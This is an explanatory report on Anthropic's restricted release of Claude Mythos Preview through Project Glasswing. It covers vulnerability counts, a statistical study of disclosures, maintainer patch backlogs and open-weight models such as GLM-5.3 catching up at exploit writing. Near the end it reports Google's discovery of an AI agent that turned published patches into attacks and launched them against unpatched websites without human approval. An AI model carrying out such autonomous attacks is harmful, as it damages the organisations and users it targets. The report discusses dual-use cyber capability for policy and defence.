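Willison, an independent software developer, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had begun receiving large numbers of good AI-written bug reports. Those reports predated the public announcement, so they showed that the general trend was real but not how far Mythos Preview was ahead of it.

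### Whom Anthropic chose, and what they received

Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are headquartered in the United States, and most make operating systems, browsers, cloud services, network equipment or security software that other organisations run. Anthropic gave more than 40 other organisations access to the model the same day but didn't name them.

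The partners could use the model on their own products and on open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published a first one after 45 days.

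In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, saying it had picked them because a successful attack on the code of any one of them could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The expansion partly answers Ee and Kraprayoon's complaint that the first partners were already at the leading edge of the industry. But an attack on a rural hospital wouldn't affect 100 million people, so such a hospital could benefit only if one of its suppliers was on the list.

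The Financial Times reported details of the list that Anthropic had not published. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the newspaper reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of the countries, which the newspaper got from an unnamed source. All 14 are friendly to the United States, and all but India are rich.

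In August Anthropic began to offer the model's results to people who weren't allowed to use the model directly. It reasoned that direct access is the most dangerous, and that customers who receive only a suggested patch or a security alert can do much less harm. It therefore put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into a scanning product for business customers, who have to approve every patch themselves. Anthropic also planned to build the model into other companies' security tools. The same model was already broadly available as Claude Fable 5, with its dual-use cyber abilities blocked. From October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, and the existing Glasswing members moved into one of them.

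### What the partners reported

In May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its security team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though Anthropic didn't say whether Mozilla put equal effort into both searches. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

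Anthropic released all these figures, and it benefits if its model looks impressive. It had good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but this kept outsiders from checking the totals. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected to being told to trust the numbers. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

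The severity ratings also deserve some doubt. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for flaws from Anthropic's own scans of open-source code that had both ratings. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. If the Glasswing partners relied on Claude's ratings, their 10,000 flaws may include many less serious ones.

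Public disclosures of serious software vulnerabilities rose sharply after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports about 1,500 high and critical CVEs from notable organisations in June. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 for July, roughly five times the monthly record before the announcement.

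It's less clear that the model itself was responsible. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, Epoch considered Mythos Preview a step change in writing exploits but had no benchmark hard enough to measure how well it finds flaws. The jump in published CVEs also coincided with up to $100 million in credits, and spending that much on an older model might have turned up many flaws too.

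### Thirteen firms with the model and 267 without

Mosk's single-author preprint from November offers a way to separate the model's effect from everything else happening in 2026. He collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. He then counted how many flaws became public in each firm's products each month.

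His firms with access, which he calls Glasswing firms, are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of routers. Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at the launch or in June. The main comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and estimates

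log(1 + N) = a + b + β × G

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The constant a is different for each firm and allows for the fact that Microsoft always has more flaws on record than a router maker. The constant b is different for each month and allows for anything that affects all firms equally. G is 1 when a firm has the model and 0 when it doesn't, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did.

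Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784, which means that access raised disclosures by about 120%. Glasswing firms each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the increase is about 36 more a month per firm, or 470 across all 13. The uncertainty is wide because there are so few firms, and a cautious method puts the increase anywhere between 40% and 240%. Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. Leaving out any one firm changed the result only moderately.

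The estimate gives each firm's proportional growth the same weight, so Amazon counts for as much as Google. Google's disclosures rose from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September, and Microsoft's rose from about 100 to 592. A version that gives large firms more weight shows disclosures roughly tripling. JPMorgan Chase had no published flaws in the period, so the study contains no information about what the bank did with the model.

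High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, and flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without an account roughly doubled. The increase also included mistakes that no automated test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

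### Is the comparison fair?

Anthropic chose its partners for their size and importance, and they differ from the Chinese firms in many ways. The 27 Chinese firms Mosk names disclosed about five flaws a month each before the launch. Five companies (Tenda, TOTOLINK, Huawei, TP-Link and Foxit) account for two thirds of the Chinese flaws in the main comparison. The method can handle a difference in size as long as disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the model. Mosk found no clear divergence between the groups before March 2026, when the launch partners were already using the model.

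Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and has barred anyone from sharing the details with overseas organisations other than the product's maker. If the authorities had become stricter in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. Mosk checked and found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese makers published about 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46, and the number of independent researchers credited with flaws in Chinese products also rose. Mosk acknowledges that officials could have withheld flaws that never reached any public database.

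A related gap in Mosk's counts is harder to check. They would miss any flaws that Chinese firms found and quietly fixed in their own code, which the firms could have done with domestic, though weaker, AI models. Before the launch, public records credited the maker's own staff with 13% of the flaws in Glasswing products but only 0.2% of those in Chinese products.

His second comparison avoids the Chinese rules. It uses 26 large firms from other countries, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks, and stops in May because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. It shows an increase of only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. This is partly because of timing, as the effect measured against the Chinese firms was also small in the first two months of access (about 27% and 68%) and grew later.

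Some of the 26 firms counted as non-users probably had access to the model. Mosk includes Cloudflare among them, although Anthropic's May report names it as a user, and any of the 40 unnamed organisations could be there too. Counting users as non-users makes the effect look smaller than it was. Cloudflare hardly affects the calculation, because it published no CVEs in April or May, even though it had just found 2,000 bugs. This is probably because it runs the affected systems itself, so customers have nothing to install. If so, CVE counts miss much of what companies with online services gained.

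In the public records, the firms' own security teams account for only part of the rise. Before access, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff, and afterwards it published 32. Flaws credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54 a month, a larger increase in absolute terms. The remaining flaws had no named finder. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but most independent researchers had only public AI models, so much of the rise might have happened even without early access. Mosk considers the internal finds the most direct evidence that access to the model mattered.

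Mosk also tested whether an older model explains the result. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and Chinese firms couldn't use that either. When he allows for a separate change from February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%, and he finds that the Glasswing firms had already pulled ahead by about 57%. The lower estimate may understate the effect of Mythos Preview, because the February change also includes March, when the launch partners had early access.

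### Did the extra flaws slow down repairs?

Mosk looked at 658 flaws reported between October 2025 and June 2026 by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers. Before the Glasswing firms had access, they fixed 28% of these flaws within 90 days, compared with 35% for other makers. Afterwards they seem to have become slightly faster, though the change could be due to chance, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The Linux distributors' median time to ship a fix for a published flaw in Glasswing software stayed at one day.

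But this covers only flaws that somebody has fixed and published. Anthropic's partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by late May and hadn't disclosed most of them, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. The two figures cover different sets of organisations, but the gap is large enough that many flaws may be awaiting repair without appearing in public records. Mosk also suggests that fixing flaws has become the bottleneck.

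### Researchers who went elsewhere

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and measured how much of each person's work that year was on Glasswing firms' code. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it. But they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code outside China, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

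The drop is small for each researcher. The 981 people who had done most of their work on Glasswing code had each found about one flaw there every 13 months, and the drop amounts to roughly one fewer every two years. Their output on that code was already falling during 2025, so the launch may not explain the whole drop.

Outsiders tripled their reports to the Glasswing firms even though these researchers cut theirs, because most of the growth came from people with no credited flaws in 2024. Mosk doesn't establish who these newcomers were or what tools they used.

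Mosk argues that early access may have indirectly helped companies that didn't get it, since experienced researchers took their skills to code that the model hadn't searched. This weakens the objection that a restricted release helps only the companies given access. But the benefit depends on whether the other companies pay for reports and have staff to act on them, and small suppliers often don't.

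### What attackers did

More disclosures could have led to more attacks, since many users install fixes slowly. Mosk checked how many of each firm's flaws attackers had exploited by publication, within a month and within three months, using catalogues of known exploited flaws from CISA and the security company VulnCheck. The baseline varies slightly because the two comparisons cover different periods.

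| Share of Glasswing firms' published flaws | Before the launch | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited before or on publication | 1.2–1.4% | −0.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Exploited within one month | 1.4–1.6% | −0.9 points | −0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Exploited within three months | 1.7–1.9% | −0.8 points (could be chance) | −1.2 points |

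Mosk attributes these apparently large improvements to dilution. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of those (1.7%) within three months. If the firms publish 470 more flaws a month and attackers still use 6.5, the share drops to 0.8%, but nobody is safer from those attacks. The number of exploited flaws didn't change measurably relative to the number at the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk's figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

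The extra publicity did no visible damage. Outsiders kept pace in writing exploit code, as the number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploits rose by about two thirds, but attackers did not make more use of that code. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) similarly found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all flaws. However, *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports from the same research that half of the flaws attackers did use came under attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier.

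Mosk found no proof that the Glasswing firms had caught flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. If they had, the number of zero-days in their products should have fallen, and it didn't. It may be too early to tell, because criminals had probably prepared most of that summer's attacks before April. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month in total, so even a large drop would be hard to see within six months.

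### How OpenAI restricted access

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Professionals can apply through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for a version with fewer restrictions on security work, which OpenAI gives to those who pass vetting. Liu, who enrolled in the programme and later applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, describes the two programmes as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to widen access and loosen the model's security restrictions through another programme, Daybreak.

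An application system can reach a small security consultancy that would never have been on Anthropic's list. But it relies on the public version's safeguards holding, since anyone who fails the vetting can still buy that version. Anthropic's approach had fewer ways to fail but excluded nearly all defenders at first. By October the two companies' approaches were more similar, because Anthropic was also selling a restricted model to everyone and accepting applications for a less restricted one.

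OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 also weakens the assumption that only Glasswing members had such abilities. On ExploitGym, a test built from 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. Epoch AI mentions a common argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks yet caused no catastrophe on release, but the public version was restricted. The similar results still suggest that some defenders Anthropic left out could do much of the same work by the end of April.

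Mosk's main comparison may credit Mythos Preview with flaws that Microsoft or Cisco found using GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Project Glasswing. The Chinese firms in the comparison couldn't use GPT-5.5 or any other American model. The 26 non-Chinese firms could buy GPT-5.5, which is a reason to take the smaller figure of 40% seriously despite its other problems.

### What would have happened without the head start

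Mosk's study gives reasonably good evidence for a narrow claim, that the firms almost certainly wouldn't have published as many flaws in the same months without Mythos Preview. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison with Chinese firms also includes the effect of other American models, while the comparison with non-Chinese firms includes some users of Mythos Preview and ends after two months. The model's own effect over the half-year probably falls between the two estimates. Mosk also treats access as continuous from April, although the White House banned access to Mythos for part of June.

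Companies received credits and publicity along with the model. A company that joins a famous programme may search its code more thoroughly with any tool, because its chief executive is paying attention and someone else is covering the cost. No firm in the data received the credits and publicity without Mythos Preview, so their effect can't be separated from the model's.

Testing the argument for a defensive window requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everybody on 7 April. Microsoft and Google could still have used it to find the same flaws, but attackers would have been searching at the same time. The Chinese firms don't provide that comparison, because the attackers who target them also lacked Mythos Preview. Strait estimates that an open-weight equivalent could arrive in early September at the earliest, so Mosk's data come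 almost entirely from months when the window was still open. They can't show what happens to flaws that remain when it closes.

The same data could provide a sharper test once attackers have comparable models. If the head start removed flaws that mattered, attackers should then find Chinese products easier to exploit than those of Glasswing firms. The result would take time to appear, because evidence of attacks on Chinese products surfaces slowly. Among the Chinese flaws that attackers exploited, the median delay between publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 175 days, while for Glasswing firms the evidence typically existed on the day of publication.

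Mosk can also see when a maker publishes a fix, but not when anyone installs it. For example, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in June may still be unpatched on a hospital's computers in December.

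## From found flaws to installed fixes

Anthropic can find a flaw in a program such as curl, but only the program's maintainers can put a fix into it, and its users then have to install the new version. Since February 2026, Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software, in addition to the Glasswing partners' work on their own products. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects. Because Anthropic publishes how many flaws reach each stage of repair, the search is a good test of whether action is timely when the finder doesn't own the code.

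### Where the flaws drop out

Claude first produces candidates, which are crashes or suspected weaknesses that nobody has checked. Anthropic passes some of them to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. It also sends some candidates straight to maintainers, for instance when they ask for all of them. The maintainers then have to confirm the flaw, write a fix and release it.

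Anthropic (2026) counts these steps on a public dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's May figures, which cover only Mythos Preview, with its November figures, which also include other Claude models.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude produced candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Firms confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received after review | 467 | 1,862 |
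| Maintainers received without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Maintainers received in total | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

Most candidates get stuck at the checking stage. By November the firms had reviewed one in six, and Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". The firms found that 94% of these were real flaws, but the rate may be lower for the rest because Anthropic prioritises the candidates that look most serious. Anthropic also says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws, though duplicates and flaws that maintainers already knew about account for some of the gap between 6,009 and 1,862.

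The share of reports with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12% between May and November, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers received about 150 new reports a week and released about 23 known fixes. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting, though they will decide that some reports aren't worth fixing.

Maintainers patched serious flaws at only a slightly higher rate. As of May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Another 827 had been confirmed but not yet reported. Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably excludes the 455 still unpatched.

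### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days Anthropic allows before publishing. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for these fixes and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

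The 90-day period no longer explains much, because every report sent by 22 May was more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, they would cover only 39%, or somewhat more if some reports were duplicates. Nobody knows how many silent fixes Anthropic has missed. The evidence for overload is stronger, because maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May but only 71% in November, though part of that drop may come from recent reports they hadn't yet had time to answer.

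### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity was harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and on which of them attackers use, so it benefits if customers conclude that raw counts of flaws mean little. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells the model that finds the flaws.

Garrity's figures come from Anthropic's ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Most entries give little more than a date, a severity rating and a hash, which is a code computed from the finding's details that lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't altered them. Garrity counted 7,349 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September.

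This count understates the repairs. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same day, up from 421 in September. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and wondered whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly. The ledger may instead lag behind the dashboard because Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends. Either way, maintainers had fixed far more than the 217 flaws that Garrity and later press reports emphasised, but only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

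Anthropic had also marked about 1,650 entries as duplicates and withdrawn 419. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, not, as Garrity reads it, a sign that other people found and fixed the flaw while Anthropic waited to report it. Anthropic noticed many duplicates only after reporting them, so some maintainers presumably received the same bug more than once. By September, the ledger also contained 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, which is better evidence for Garrity's point. The withdrawals are harder to interpret because they include mistakes and known issues but also entries that Anthropic replaced after editing the details.

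Garrity also asks how the share of real findings could have risen to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. Anthropic counts duplicates as real, along with bugs that maintainers decline to fix. Its percentage measures how often Claude is right that a bug exists, so it can be high even when many reports are no use to the people who receive them.

Garrity counted 442 CVEs from Anthropic's findings, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used two. At the 1.4% rate that VulnCheck found for all flaws in the first half of the year, attackers would have used about six. Garrity thinks the low number shows that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But there would also be few attacks if maintainers had fixed the flaws in time, and many of the CVEs are too recent for attackers to have made much use of them.

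### What the reports cost maintainers

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's findings without human review to open-source projects that sign up. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Garrity objects that the scanner shifts validation onto maintainers. His example is curl, whose team had rejected 19 of the first 34 reports and had yet to assess some of the others.

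Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, later gave the results for all 45 reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. He and his colleagues accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, and Claude had rated 44 as low severity. Stenberg complained that Claude is far too quick to call a bug a vulnerability, although he noted that curl has also raised its own threshold. He found the reports too long, and most of the suggested patches needed human work. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote, and he said the team might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

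But in September an Anthropic researcher had already used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. According to *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts on Stenberg's blog, the security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Even an overloaded team can act quickly on a clear and serious report, but it first has to pick that report out from dozens of minor ones.

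Curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by the time Stenberg wrote about the scanner. After each release, researchers add to their work by using AI to search the new fixes for mistakes and similar flaws. Since 26 October the team has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but he sees no way to avoid it.

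Other maintainers have been happier. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which makes widely used encryption software, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that Anthropic's reports, including the raw ones, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Testers assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had produced and Claude had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Stenberg's batch was mostly low-rated findings, so these results don't contradict his experience.

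### Why large vendors fix more

This is consistent with Mosk's finding that firms with early access disclosed many more flaws in their products. A company that scans its own code doesn't have to report flaws to outsiders and wait for an answer. Its engineers know how customers use the software, they are paid to repair it, and the company decides when to release the fix.

In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, maintainers of open-source projects had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the businesses fixing their own code.

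The gap in flaws found is larger still. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, while Anthropic's open-source search found about 5,500 between April and October. These figures come from Anthropic and count flaws that were verified, not necessarily repaired. But Microsoft's published fixes leave little doubt that a big vendor can repair thousands of flaws.

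Large vendors build open-source components into their own products. A vendor can repair its own copy of a component, but other users still depend on the maintainers for a fix, and anyone who compares the repaired copy with the public one may learn where the flaw is.

### Installing the fixes

Microsoft fixed 1,407 flaws in its October 2026 release, a record, according to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). In November it fixed nearly 1,100 more. Hackaday reports that this brought the year's total above 5,100, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Microsoft reports known attacks on only one flaw in each release.

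Microsoft bundles these fixes, so administrators don't have to install them one by one, but a bundle can also break something. The September update stopped some office VPN connections from working, and the October one left some users unable to turn a Windows security feature on or off. Testing each update for a few weeks before installing it is sensible, especially when attackers are using so few of the flaws, but nobody can tell in advance which flaws they will use next.

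Some fixes also need more than installation. In October the developers of PHP, which runs on many web servers, released a patch for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. After installing it, administrators had to restart the server, because the vulnerable code stays in memory until they do.

Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, which are the ones they have most reason to patch quickly, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported on 19 October. If the three months run from the release of the fix, installation alone would take up three quarters of a four-month window. If a software maker spent the first 13 weeks finding and fixing its flaws, a typical customer would install the fix about two months after the window closed.

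### Attacks made from patches

Working out a flaw from its published fix used to take attackers skill and time. In November 2026 Google's threat intelligence team reported the first case it had seen of AI doing the whole job. The AI system, found on an exposed server, turned newly released fixes into attacks and launched them at websites that hadn't updated, without a person approving any step. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* notes how quickly Google's assessment had changed. In March Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, had said it didn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

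Speed matters more than sophistication when installing fixes. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) describes attacks in August on PaperCut, a printer management program. According to research that Google cites, attackers appear to have used language models to prepare a mass attack within four days of the flaws becoming public. An organisation that took the typical three months to install the fixes would have been exposed for nearly all of that time.

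Google found only one such server. It held data stolen from victims, but it also held more ordinary hacking tools that could have been used to steal that data. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026), Google thinks current systems of this kind leave traces that make them easier to catch. Many AI-written attacks also don't work. Hundreds of useless ones appeared online after the PHP fix, though defenders still had to spend time checking them.

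The system on the server used several frontier models as well as models running on the operator's own computer. Attackers can therefore do this work without waiting for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview. A fix narrows the search so much that a weaker model may be enough. Once a maker has fixed a flaw, the time users have depends on when the patch is released, and the open-weight lag hardly matters. A defender with early access can use the whole lag to find a flaw, but customers may have only days to install the fix after it comes out.

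### What would speed each step

Finding flaws needs no further help. Checking them goes faster when the report includes a working demonstration, because an engineer can run it to see the problem. Arapov called that "basically job done for an engineer". OSS Scanner removes the wait for a human reviewer, but Anthropic says it is meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The most overloaded projects would still need someone else to check their reports, and Anthropic could speed this up by paying for more reviewers.

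Reporting could improve with little effort. Anthropic could merge duplicates before sending anything and put the few serious flaws at the top. Stenberg advises researchers to include a short opening paragraph written by a human, a way to reproduce the problem and a suggested patch, and to ask the project how it wants to receive a large batch.

Writing and reviewing the fixes takes people, and money helps only if it reaches those people. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, which TNW (2026) says will go to patching urgent flaws, automating repairs and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. But credits pay for using the model, and a volunteer with no spare time needs paid time or a colleague. Shorter disclosure deadlines, such as the 30 days Anthropic will allow for serious flaws from January 2027, put pressure on maintainers without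 giving them either. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that maintainers may "burn out and give up".

Projects can release serious fixes early, as curl did in September, and leave the rest for the next regular version. Anthropic advises developers to make updating as easy as possible and to keep pressing users of old versions to update. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*. This could save days during an attack, but the customer takes on the risk that the patch breaks something.

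Organisations that can't install every fix quickly can choose which to install first. Hackaday suggests starting with CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used, which it says included only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026. In November CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix one of them, a flaw affecting OpenSSH on some Linux systems. The list is a good guide to what to fix today, but a flaw is added only after somebody has been attacked. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings, two-factor login and thorough logs.

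Some devices will never get a fix, so CISA told federal agencies to remove unsupported routers and firewalls. Researchers at the security company Forescout showed that publicly available AI models could find flaws in discontinued devices on a limited budget.

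## When open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview

On 14 August 2026, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that wrote attacks about as well. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, so anyone could download the model by September. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 421 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. GLM-5.3 came closer to the best closed models on some tests than on others, so the date open-weight models caught up depends on which ability a defender is worried about.

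### The British measurement in July

When AISI published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July, the strongest open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts per model at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber. But only eight of AISI's 70 tasks were at expert level, where Mythos Preview had stood out.

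The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. One network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track during a long task. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier on cyber.

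AISI's "4 to 7 months" therefore combines two results, four months for single skills and nearly seven for long attacks. AISI trusts the second result less because it has only a few simulated networks, all undefended. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The same kind of testing had given a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

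Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a sign that they might. It reported on 23 July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 32% on a test of exploit writing and beaten GLM-5.2. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights at the end of July.

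### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the same test

That test was ExploitBench, which the security company Bugcrowd and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University launched in May 2026. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into an attack. At the highest of its five levels, the model can run any command on the target. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, reached that level on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. No other model reached it.

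Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. These rates aren't directly comparable with the May figure of 21 flaws out of 41, which counts flaws the model exploited at least once, because Anthropic's figures count single attempts.

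Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, since a model might remember published ones from its training data. In one session GLM-5.3 worked for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, and found several in a browser. It combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Anthropic reported the flaws to the maintainer. GLM-5.3 also took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks from an internal test, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

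In Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had given defenders a head start against "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like this one, so its warning needed outside confirmation. CAISI supplied some on 17 September when, Kumari reports, it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at building attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

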